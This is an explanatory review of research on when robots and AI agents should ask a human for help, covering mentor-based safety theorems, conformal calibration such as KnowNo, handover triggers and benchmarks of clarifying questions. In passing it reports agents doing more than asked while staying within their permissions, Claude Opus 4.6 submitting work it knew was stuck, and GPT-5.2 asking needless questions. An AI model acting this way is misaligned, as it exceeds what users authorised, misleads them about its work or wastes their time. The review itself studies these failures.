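|μₜ(x, πᵐ(x)) - μₜ(x, πᵐ(x′))| ≤ L‖x - x′‖

Here x is the current situation, written as a list of n numbers, and x′ is another situation. πᵐ gives the mentor's action in each, ‖x - x′‖ is the distance between them, and L limits how quickly advice becomes unreliable with distance. If L is 0.1, using advice from a situation 0.02 away adds at most 0.002 to the robot's chance of catastrophe.

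Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent cannot be safe in general if the share of steps on which it asks its mentor for help approaches zero. In the worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. Their proof divides the possible situations into strips. In each strip, one of two actions is safe, and knowing which one is safe there reveals nothing about the other strips.

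Suppose there are 10,000 strips and the agent asks 1,000 questions over a million steps. It asks nothing in at least 9,000 of the strips, so it has to guess there and is wrong on about 450,000 steps. With L = 1, a wrong action carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but with that many wrong actions the agent's chance of surviving the run is about 0.001%.

### When the agent can ask less often

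The agent can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible pattern of yes-or-no actions. Consider policies that cross a slope only if it is gentler than some limit. The class allows either answer for a single slope, but no policy in it crosses the steeper of two slopes and refuses the gentler one, so the VC dimension is 1. The proof also requires that situations don't concentrate too heavily in any small range. If an adversary can choose every situation, the class must have finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is a stricter condition.

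Plaut and colleagues' algorithm repeats four steps:

1. It gives each candidate policy a weight and selects one, usually at random in proportion to the weights.
2. With a small probability, it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of policies that would have acted differently.
3. It looks for a similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose the action that the selected policy recommends.
4. If none is close enough, it asks the mentor. Otherwise, it takes the action.

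Learning from the random questions limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each mistake can be. When the agent uses both, its total regret and the share of steps on which it asks a question approach zero.

The 2024 paper leaves open whether an agent could also earn a high reward when its actions permanently change its surroundings. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can. The newer paper compares separate runs by the agent and the mentor from the same starting point, so an agent that falls into a trap keeps losing reward relative to a mentor who avoided it.

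The proof splits the agent's shortfall into the loss from reaching worse states than the mentor and the loss from choosing worse actions in the states it reaches. The algorithm never observes rewards or risks, so its safety guarantee holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues apply the guarantee to definitions based on which states an action leads to, and show that the agent reaches bad states only slightly more often than the mentor does. The average reward it loses per step then approaches zero, as does its rate of questions.

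Their limit on the number of questions grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The table shows what this implies if we ignore the constant factors, which depend on the problem:

| Numbers describing a situation (n) | Share of steps with a question in a million-step run | Steps in a run before the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

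The limit rises so quickly because the agent may need a nearby answer for every region of the space. Ten regions along each of two dimensions make 100 regions, while ten along each of ten dimensions make 10 billion. These are upper limits, so an agent that meets a narrow range of situations could ask far fewer questions. For a camera image with thousands of pixels, though, the theorem's limit is so high that the agent could ask a question at almost every step of any realistic run without exceeding it.

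### Planning for the worst plausible world

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), the agent uses a set of *world models* rather than a measure of similarity. Each world model is a program that predicts what the agent will observe and what reward it will receive after each action. The agent ranks the models by probability and takes them from the top until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level β. It then finds the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those models.

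In the red-ground example, an agent with β = 0.85 leaves out the ruinous hypothesis, which has a probability of 0.1, and crosses. With β = 0.95, it must include that hypothesis, so it takes the detour.

To decide whether to defer, the agent samples one world model and one model of the mentor's policy, each in proportion to its probability. It then calculates how much reward that policy would earn in that world. If this exceeds the agent's worst-case reward by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if the highest worst-case reward the agent can achieve is zero, the lowest possible value in this setup.

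Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor and that its probability of deferring approaches zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor flips a coin to choose between an action that earns 1 unit and one that earns 0.5, the agent learns to favor the first.

Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened before, such as a robot driving on red ground. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

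(1 - β) / (c_E · w(μ))

w(μ) is the initial probability of the true world model μ. c_E compares this with the initial probability of a second model, which matches the true one until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The two models make the same predictions as long as E hasn't happened, so experience can't make the second less plausible relative to the first. If β is high enough, the second model stays among those the agent considers, and any action that causes E has a worst-case reward of zero. The agent chooses something else or defers.

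Cohen and Hutter's agent has a ruinous model for every event that its class of programs can detect, even events nobody thought to list. This addresses a problem from the previous section, where a robot without the ruinous hypothesis assigned no value to asking. But the agent is also cautious about harmless events, so it may never find out whether red ground is safe.

The guarantee can also require extreme pessimism. Suppose w(μ) is 0.01 and c_E is 0.001. β would have to be 0.9999999 to limit the probability of causing E to 1%. With β = 0.95, the formula gives a limit above 1, which provides no guarantee. If the agent first watches the mentor work until the true model has a probability of 0.5, a β of 0.999995 is enough for the 1% limit.

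Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, simplify this design. Real rewards range from 0 to 1, but the agent's models also allow for a large loss, -L. Once the agent has learned to expect high rewards, it has little to gain from an unfamiliar plan and much to lose. It hands control to a mentor when its expected value falls to -1 or below, and at random times to learn from the mentor. Cohen and Hutter proved only that their agent would eventually match its mentor, while Ebtekar and Cohen also prove how quickly theirs does.

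The random handovers become rarer, but slowly. At step t, one starts with probability t^(-1/3) and lasts ln t / (6(1 - γ)) steps, where γ is how much the agent values a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. With γ = 0.99, and not counting handovers for safety, the mentor would be in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step, 26% around the billionth and 4% around the trillionth. A trusted program would suit the role of mentor on this schedule better than a person would.

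### Which assumptions hold in practice?

All of these agents need a safe mentor. Plaut and colleagues guarantee that the agent will be nearly as safe as its mentor, which means little if the mentor is likely to fail. A mentor with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each step would have almost no chance of getting through a million steps without causing one. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

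However, as Ebtekar and Cohen point out, the mentor only needs to know one safe action, not to recognize every dangerous plan. A groundskeeper who can't judge a robot's complicated route may still be able to tell it to stay on the gravel.

The mentor also has to answer before the agent acts. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that a mentor may not always be available. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) says that a related method, which imitates a trusted policy, may need continuing human oversight, and calls this a significant drawback. If a robot has to act 20 times without an answer, at a 0.5% risk each time, the total chance of catastrophe may rise by up to 10 percentage points. The theorems don't limit the risk of each such action, so developers would have to establish it separately for whatever the robot does when it gets no answer.

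One of the agent's hypotheses also has to be true. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class and always gives the same action in the same situation. Two supervisors who disagree about wet grass don't share such a policy. Cohen and Hutter can use a class broad enough to include every computable world model, but then no computer can do the calculations in general. A shorter list makes the calculations possible but may exclude the true world, in which case w(μ) is zero and their formula no longer gives a limit. Developers can still use the underlying idea by adding a model in which an untried action is ruinous.

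For robots that use cameras, the 2025 algorithm's weakest assumption is that its similarity measure gives exact distances between situations. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector, and they call building one a major open problem. If the robot's software can't tell red ground from gravel, the theorem guarantees nothing, and a novelty detector would fail too.

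Even with perfect distances and a perfect mentor, the impossibility result means that an agent can't be sure of operating safely with few questions unless it knows more about how the mentor's advice varies. But real surroundings may be much easier than the proof's worst case, and most robots start with some experience, unlike the agent in the proof. Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions, because the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking.

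## How do robots decide when to ask?

A robot may need to ask a person what they want or how to do it. For example, it might ask which bowl should go in the microwave, or ask someone to take the controls and guide the gripper. In the second case, the person's help may reveal nothing new about the goal. Practical systems for both kinds of request don't need the exact distances between situations that the previous section's algorithms assume. They use records of past cases to set the conditions for asking.

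### Multiple-choice plans

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, describe KnowNo, which later researchers have used as a starting point. It uses a language model to plan the robot's next step and to judge whether the instruction is clear enough to follow. Suppose a person says "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. KnowNo proceeds as follows:

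1. The language model receives the instruction, a written description of the scene and some examples. It writes four possible next steps, labeled A to D, and the software adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The software asks the model which option is right and records the probability that the model gives to each letter.
3. The software keeps every option whose probability reaches a calibrated cut-off.
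4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose among the remaining options.

The letters make options of different lengths comparable. A language model computes the probability of a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its parts, so longer sentences tend to score lower. If every word had a probability of 0.8, a five-word plan would score 0.33 and a ten-word plan 0.11, even if both were equally sensible.

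### Calibrating the cut-off

The model's probabilities may be unreliable, so KnowNo chooses its cut-off by conformal prediction. Developers collect past cases and have a person label the right option in each. The error score of a case is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right option. With N cases and a target of 1 - ε, developers sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 - ε), rounded up.

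With 19 past cases and a 90% target, this is the 18th smallest score, because 20 × 0.9 = 18. If that score is 0.83, KnowNo keeps options with a probability of at least 0.17. Suppose four options in a new case have probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05. The first two remain, so the robot asks. If the probabilities were 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15, only the first would remain and the robot would act, even though that option's probability is still 0.55.

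The method works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the 19 old ones, its error score is equally likely to fall in any of 20 positions among theirs. The right option stays on the list if that score is no higher than the 18th smallest old score, and the chance of this is 18 in 20.

### What the guarantee covers

The remaining options are guaranteed to include the right one with at least 90% probability, provided that the past cases and the new case are independent draws from the same distribution. This probability is an average over all the sets of past cases the developers might have collected. With any particular set of 19, there is about a 42% chance that the true rate is below 90% and an 8% chance that it is below 80%. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 cases and adjusted the cut-off so that the target would hold for 99% of possible sets. Labeling the cases took about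 an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for longer tasks.

Many tasks need several decisions, which aren't independent because each one affects what the robot encounters next. Ren and colleagues therefore treat the whole task as one case. Its error score is one minus the lowest probability that the model gave to the right option at any step, so probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.6 give a score of 0.8. A cut-off set from these scores keeps the right option at every step in at least the target share of tasks.

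To guarantee that the robot will complete its task, Ren and colleagues also assume that people answer correctly, the written description covers the relevant objects, and the robot can carry out the chosen plan.

Like other conformal guarantees, this one is weakest in a new situation, because the past cases don't show how often the model is wrong there. Suppose developers calibrate a delivery robot on grass, gravel and pavement. At the strip of red ground, the language model gives "cross" a probability of 0.95, since most firm surfaces are safe to drive on. Only that option remains, so the robot crosses without asking. Option E offers little protection, because its probability comes from the same model.

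A developer may not see the problem in the overall figures. If 5% of cases during deployment are new and the right option is dropped from the list in all of them, the overall rate falls only from 90% to 85.5%. Even without distribution shift, a 90% guarantee can hold while the robot misreads every instruction of a rare kind that makes up 5% of the calibration cases.

### How often KnowNo asked

Ren and colleagues first tested KnowNo on a simulated arm that moved blocks and bowls. The instructions left open which object the person meant, how many to move, or where to put them. Over 200 trials per setting, KnowNo came closest overall to the target success rate of 85%. At some success levels, it needed 24% less help on the most ambiguous instructions than Simple Set, a method that adds options in order of probability until their total probability passes a chosen level.

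Ren and colleagues then used physical robots. In one task, an arm sorted toy food for a simulated person who liked eggs and fruit but disliked donuts and candy. They gave the language model only some of these preferences. In the other task, a mobile robot worked in an office kitchen. The targets were 75% and 85%. They tuned Simple Set to match KnowNo's rate of correct plans.

| Task | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
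|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
| Kitchen | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

The robot's questions about food were about what the person wanted, and they nearly doubled the share of completed tasks. But the robot asked at least one question in 92% of those trials, which would be tiresome at home. The language model, PaLM-2L, is also old, and a better one might need less help, because conformal prediction compensates for a weak model by making the robot ask more often. When Ren and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for the kitchen plans, without the physical robot, the system still met the 85% target but asked in 86% of cases.

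In the kitchen, the robot had the correct plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%. KnowNo can ask which object to pick up but has no trigger for asking how to grasp it.

### Handing over the controls

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) studies a robot that has a fixed goal but may lack the skill to reach it. The robot learns by imitating a person. When it needs help, it gives that person control, then adds their movements to its training data.

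Either high novelty or high risk can trigger the handover. The software estimates novelty with an ensemble of policies trained on different random samples of the person's demonstrations, and it treats a state as novel if the policies propose very different movements. For risk, a network estimates the robot's chance of reaching the goal from its current state, giving less weight to success that would take longer. The risk is 1 minus this estimate. It can be high even in a familiar state, such as when the robot has to fit a ring over a peg.

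The supervisor chooses a query budget, such as 1% of time steps. For that budget, the software sets the novelty and risk thresholds at the 99th percentile of the scores from states the robot has already visited. Because either measure can trigger a request, the total may exceed the budget. In a simulated ring-and-peg task, novelty triggered handovers on 1.15% of steps and risk on another 0.79%.

The person keeps control until the robot's proposed movements are close to theirs and the risk is below its median. This condition is stricter than the one for asking, so control doesn't keep switching back and forth.

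Hoque and colleagues trained several versions on the ring task, starting from 30 demonstrations. They then tested each version alone and with a person available.

| Method | Success alone | Success with help |
|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| Person watches and decides when to intervene | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 |

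Both triggers contributed, but helping took the person considerable effort. During training, the person made about 44 movements per successful attempt with ThriftyDAgger, compared with 20 if they decided for themselves when to intervene. In the later test with help, the person made about a fifth of all movements. The budget limits how often the robot asks but not how long the person stays in control.

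In a second experiment, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory card game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average, compared with 5.1 for the next best methods, and the participants found 33 pairs of cards instead of 21. Hoque and colleagues also trained a physical surgical robot to route a cable around four pegs using camera images. The robot succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts alone and in all 15 with help.

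Everyone agreed on where the ring and the cable should go, so these results only cover questions about how to do a task. The same triggers could fail to prompt a question about what people want. A delivery robot that can easily drive across red ground is likely to reach the customer, so its estimated risk is low. If every policy in its ensemble also drives straight ahead, the novelty score is low too, and the robot crosses without asking whether it should.

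### Detecting failure in newer robot models

Many recent robots use *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. These models may never produce a written plan for KnowNo's multiple-choice test to check, so researchers have trained detectors to estimate whether the robot is about to fail, based on the model's internal activity or the movements it outputs.

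*SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that calculates a failure score at every moment. Conformal prediction on successful runs sets a threshold that changes during the task. This limits false alarms but not missed failures.

Among newer systems, *FailureSpot* (2026) tries to identify when a failure begins. It sets its threshold from successful runs on familiar tasks and tests it on unfamiliar ones. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) raises an alarm if either of two measures is high, and tests this method on six physical tasks. *SAFECAST* (2026) builds on SAFE to address distribution shift in images and instructions.

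A robot needs to know what is going wrong to ask for the right help. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tests whether a failure detector can also identify the type of failure. On a physical robot, one version identified the correct type 54.3% of the time under conditions seen in training and 21.7% under unseen conditions, compared with 20% for guessing. Two other versions did worse than guessing under unseen conditions. A robot in a new situation might detect that something is wrong but be unable to tell a person what it needs.

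### Calibrating requests for help

Vision-language-action models often produce movements as a series of *tokens*, much as a language model produces words. *INSIGHT* (2025) trains a separate model to decide when to request help, based on how uncertain the robot's model is about each token and how that uncertainty changes over time. Training on detailed labels gave the most reliable results, though less detailed labels were a practical substitute. *INSIGHT* finds conformal prediction useful mainly as a baseline and argues that robots acting over many steps need methods designed for that purpose.

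Conformal prediction is also less helpful when a model gives nearly all its probability to one action, whether or not that action is right. *ENCP* (2026) addresses this in robots that follow written directions. It rescales the model's confidence and calibrates over whole journeys, so the robot can ask before one wrong turn leads to others.

*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) instead calibrates the trigger for asking on whether the robot completes its task. The robot retrieves recorded demonstrations that look similar to its current view and uses them to choose a movement. A small network estimates how far that movement is from what an expert would do, and the robot asks a person when the estimate exceeds a threshold.

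To choose the threshold, developers run the robot on trial tasks at each candidate value and count the failures. A candidate passes if a robot whose true failure rate was at the permitted limit would be unlikely to fail so few times. The test becomes stricter as the number of candidates grows, because a larger set is more likely to include a bad threshold that passes by luck. Developers then choose the passing threshold that produced the fewest requests.

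Suppose the limit is a 20% failure rate, there are ten candidates, and the developers accept a 5% chance of approving any bad one. With 50 trial tasks, a candidate can fail at most 2 and still be approved. With 200, it can fail at most 25, but the developers must run 2,000 trials across all ten candidates, which is manageable in a simulator but slow on a physical robot.

Liu and colleagues tested three robot models on four groups of simulated tasks. Asking for help raised average success by 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points, and the robots met their targets in 11 of 12 cases. One model succeeded on 62.8% of tasks without help and 72.0% when it asked on 49% of its decisions. When it asked equally often but at random, it succeeded on 65.5%. When it asked based on how different the current view looked from the recorded demonstrations, it succeeded on 68.1%, although it asked on about 60% of decisions.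 This suggests that visual novelty was a poorer guide to missing skill than an estimate of the error itself.

The robot stored the expert's corrections and asked less often in later rounds. But each addition to its memory changed how it behaved, so the guarantee no longer applied to the old threshold and the developers had to calibrate again on new trials. The expert in these tests was another trained policy, which supplied a movement whenever the robot asked. The results are therefore about how to do a task, and they don't include the time a person would take to answer.

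### Choosing between a question and a handover

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, point out that KnowNo assumes the robot can carry out any plan the person chooses. Their own robot can ask what is wanted or request help with how to do it, and it uses a single calculation to choose between them:

1. The robot's policy proposes ten sequences of movements.
2. A world model predicts the outcome of each, and a model that processes images and text describes each outcome in words.
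3. Another such model assigns probabilities to the different outcomes and to "none of the above".
4. Conformal prediction determines which options remain.

If one option remains, the robot acts. If several remain, it asks the person to clarify the instruction. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take the controls, and later learns from their corrections.

The model may be overconfident when it assigns these probabilities directly. Suppose a user asks the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten proposals use the right-hand hole. The model tends to give that hole a high probability without accounting for the possibility that the user is left-handed. Yuan and colleagues therefore have the model first list the request's possible meanings, with a probability for each, and then evaluate the options under each meaning.

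If the model gives a 90% chance that the user is right-handed, the right-hand hole gets a probability of 0.9 and "none of the above" gets 0.1. Both are above the cut-off of 0.08, so the robot asks which side the user wants. If the user says left, only "none of the above" should remain, and the robot then asks for a demonstration. The possible meanings serve as reward hypotheses, so this method will also fail to ask about a meaning that the model doesn't list.

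Yuan and colleagues tested physical robots on placing a cup in a bin and inserting a block. In the cup task, using the model to select movements without calibration improved success by 45% on clear instructions but only 15% on ambiguous ones. Asking clarifying questions added another 15% on the ambiguous ones.

The robot also needed fewer handovers. In the block task, people intervened on about 5% of steps, compared with 6% when they watched the robot and decided for themselves when to step in, and 26% when an ensemble of policies triggered the handovers. But Yuan and colleagues counted each clarifying question as a single step, however long the person took to answer. That makes questions look like little work compared with physical corrections, and a busy supervisor might disagree.

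### Questions about preferences

Some recent systems focus on what the user wants. The robot in *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025) checks whether an instruction is ambiguous before it moves. If a user says "Give me the mug" and there are several mugs, it asks questions until the instruction is clear, then carries it out. *CLARA* (2026) reports that models that process images and text tend to overestimate how well they understand vague commands unless given specific guidance. Clarifying questions produced images closer to what users intended, but the method has not yet been tried on robots in real-world settings.

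A preference can remain ambiguous even when the instruction is clear, as with the robot that carries coffee past a laptop. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues look for this ambiguity by measuring how much each feature varies between demonstrations. Features that the teacher attended to tend to vary less. The robot compares this variation with simulations in which the teacher either does or doesn't care about the feature. If the teacher seems to have given the feature little attention, the robot says it is uncertain how to handle it and asks for more demonstrations.

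Twelve people tried this with a physical arm. Their new demonstrations improved the learned reward function when the robot named the feature it was uncertain about. On average, the reward function got slightly worse when the robot asked without an explanation or showed what it had learned before asking. The robot always named the correct feature in this study, which it may not do in practice.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues had another twelve people compare pairs of simulated trajectories instead of moving an arm. Telling them which feature to consider made the questions easier to answer and improved the learned reward, but one participant was unsure how much weight to give that feature against the others. In the paper's simulations, when only one feature was uncertain, focusing every question on it helped at first but later made the reward function worse, because the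 answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the rest.

These preference questions come after teaching, when the person has time to compare options. Merker and colleagues showed the trajectories in simulation because running arbitrary ones on a real arm would be unsafe. A robot that found the same ambiguity while holding hot coffee would also need a safe way to wait for the answer.

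## How do AI assistants decide when to ask?

An AI assistant built on a language model gets its goal from a written request, and most requests leave something out. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of an assistant submitting receipts from a business trip. The expense system at the user's company flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The assistant doesn't know the cap, so it asks whether to look up the expense policy on the company's shared drive. It could learn the cap from the policy, but not whether the user would rather pay the difference or request an exception.

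*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorts missing details into goals, constraints, inputs and context. "Write the summary" leaves the goal unclear, because it could mean a paragraph or ten pages. "Book a reasonable flight" omits a constraint, the budget. "Use the latest dataset" doesn't identify the input, and "send the report to the team" lacks the context needed to know which team. In a typical question recorded in *AM-Bench* (2026), a coding agent asked which company's transactions it should identify, where to save them and in what format.

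A request can also state the goal clearly but allow several approaches. A user who wants a faster website may accept smaller images but not a more expensive server. In other cases, the assistant has found a way to do the task that the user may not have authorized, such as deleting old files to make room for new ones.

Careful writing doesn't remove all of these gaps. *TestJack* (2026) audited DeepSWE, a set of coding tasks whose prompts were written from scratch and reviewed, and found 29 of the 113 prompts underspecified.

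Instead of asking or guessing silently, an assistant can state its assumption and continue. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' responses by whether they ask, continue under an explicit assumption, or show no awareness that information is missing. The user can correct an explicit assumption, but often only after the agent has finished the work.

### Triggers and trained habits

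The software around a language model can use an explicit rule to trigger a question, as KnowNo does for robots with its calibrated cut-off. Such rules are common for permissions. For example, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, by default requires the user to approve each action. Developers can easily inspect and change a permission rule, but it depends on what the agent is about to do, not on whether the user's wishes are unclear, so it won't trigger a question if the agent has misread the request but every step is permitted. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes software practitioners whose agents stayed within their permissions but did more than they had been asked to do.

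Clarifying questions usually come from a trained habit. A language model builds its reply one token at a time, and it asks a question when its training has made a question the likely reply. Developers have no separate uncertainty score to compare with a threshold. Anthropic trains this habit by putting Claude in ambiguous situations and reinforcing its choice to pause rather than assume. The written constitution Anthropic uses in training also favors asking for clarification.

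Instructions can make an assistant ask more or less often. Pu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 tasks with missing information and varied what its instructions said about the user. In 300 trials, the model asked 266 questions when the instructions said the user was sitting with it, waiting to answer, and 124 when they said the user was very busy and available only if a wrong guess would cause a factual failure. The answers raised the average share of sub-goals completed by 25.6 percentage points in the first case and 16.7 in the second, so the 142 additional questions added only 8.9 points.

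The user's wording also affects how often agents ask. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personalities. On tasks that required an action, agents asked a question, mostly to get confirmation, in 78% of cases when the user wanted to review the action first. They asked in 16% of cases when the user told them to go ahead.

### How often Claude Code asks

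Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than people interrupted it. The table gives the most common reasons the agent stopped to ask and the most common reasons people interrupted it.

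| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user choose an approach | 35% | To correct it or supply technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To find out what a vague or incomplete request meant | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
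| To ask for login details or other access | 12% | They preferred to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

About a third of the agent's stops were to get test results or access, which reveal little about what the user wants. When the agent offers a choice of approaches, the user's answer may reveal a preference, or it may only settle a technical detail.

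Anthropic cautions that the agent may stop at the wrong moments and ask unnecessary questions. Product features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent presents a plan for approval before it starts, may also affect the figures. Claude itself classified the sessions, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the data by hand.

The increase in questions on complex tasks is also hard to interpret, because complex tasks contain more decisions. If a task has ten times as many decisions but leads to twice as many questions, the agent is asking about a smaller share of the decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, estimates that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. The agent settles most of the details itself, including some the user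 may care about.

### Training a model to ask useful questions

A common way to train language models has people compare two replies to the same request and choose the better one. A clarifying question doesn't answer the request, so people may prefer a complete answer that guesses what the user meant. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why models often guess. Their method scores a question by the answers it leads to:

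1. Language models write six clarifying questions and one direct answer to a request that has several acceptable answers.
2. For each acceptable answer, a simulated user who wants that answer replies to each clarifying question.
3. Another model uses each reply to give a final answer.
4. The score of a clarifying question is the share of simulated users who get the answer they want. The score of the direct answer is the share who wanted that answer.
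5. Training makes higher-scoring responses more likely. If a question and the direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

Suppose four users ask who won the football final, and three of them mean soccer. A direct answer about soccer satisfies 75% of them. Asking which sport they mean could satisfy all four, so training favors asking. But if the model would get the American football result wrong, asking also satisfies only 75%, and training favors the direct answer. The model therefore learns to ask only when the reply would help it give a correct answer.

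Zhang and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards. They scored how well the final answers matched what the users wanted, on a scale from 0 to 100. Models that always asked a question scored about 4 to 6 points higher with this training than with a standard reward model. Learning when to ask was harder. A version of Llama 2 that chose whether to ask or answer scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 when it asked equally often but about randomly chosen requests.

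Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, use a model's own best questions to train it. A user who asks for a pasta recipe may be vegetarian or may love traditional lasagna, and the model has to find out which. Each round has four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads a task and an invented person's profile, and writes an ideal response for that person.
2. The model in training receives only the task. It holds ten short conversations with a simulated user who has the profile, asking up to three questions in each.
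3. The software keeps the conversation that makes the ideal response most probable.
4. The original model trains on the questions from the best conversations and on the responses that followed them. The resulting model then generates the conversations for the next round.

Andukuri and colleagues created 25,500 combinations of tasks and people. After two rounds, the trained model's responses were better than the original model's on 72% of tasks. Step 4 includes the responses because a model trained only on questions became worse at answering. The researchers set the number of questions in each conversation, so this method teaches a model what to ask but not whether to ask.

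### Removing information from a task

Researchers can test whether an agent asks when it should by taking a task it can already do and hiding information it needs. Pu and colleagues created 285 incomplete versions of tasks from three existing benchmarks by removing one or two details from each. They ran agents on each version to check whether the missing details mattered, then added a simulated user who could supply them.

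The table shows results for four models on tasks that require software tools. A model succeeds at a task if at least one of its three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Success on the original task | Success with details missing | Success when it could ask | Attempts with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
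| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Asking recovered much, but not all, of the lost success. Some of the remaining gap may come from how Pu and colleagues chose the tasks. They kept only those that several of the models had already completed, and a model that succeeded once might fail on another try even with full information.

Models that asked questions in one kind of work didn't reliably ask in another. On code repair, Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of attempts and its success rate didn't improve, while GPT-5.2 asked in 81% and raised its success rate from 69% to 91%. However, a language model that reviewed GPT-5.2's questions across the benchmarks found unnecessary ones in 38% of the attempts where GPT-5.2 asked anything.

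How a detail goes missing also affects whether an agent notices. Pu and colleagues found that vague phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, while deleting the detail completely could make the gap more obvious.

### Finding gaps while working

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) hid 1,131 gaps across 300 coding and database tasks. An agent would discover most of these gaps only after starting work. For example, one database task is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick", and other tasks contain contradictory instructions. A simulated person supplies the missing information only if the agent's question targets one of the gaps.

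The benchmark measures *recall*, the share of gaps that the agent asks about, and *precision*, the share of its questions that target a gap. It combines them in a score called Ask-F1, which equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). An agent that asks 50 questions and finds four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

The table shows the results on database tasks, again counting a success if any of three attempts worked.

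| Model | Success with full information | Success when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |

On coding tasks, no model succeeded more than 9.4% of the time when it had to ask. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models have learned a lot about common programming practice and use that knowledge to fill gaps with plausible guesses.

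These success rates are low partly because an agent must resolve every gap in a task to pass, and each task has three to five. If an agent had an independent 61% chance of finding each of four gaps, it would find them all in only 14% of single attempts. Trinh and colleagues also rejected tasks that agents could often pass without asking, so the benchmark doesn't show how often agents fail in ordinary work because they didn't ask.

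Claude Opus 4.6 didn't always ask a question when it detected a problem. In 45% of one category of its failures, it acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

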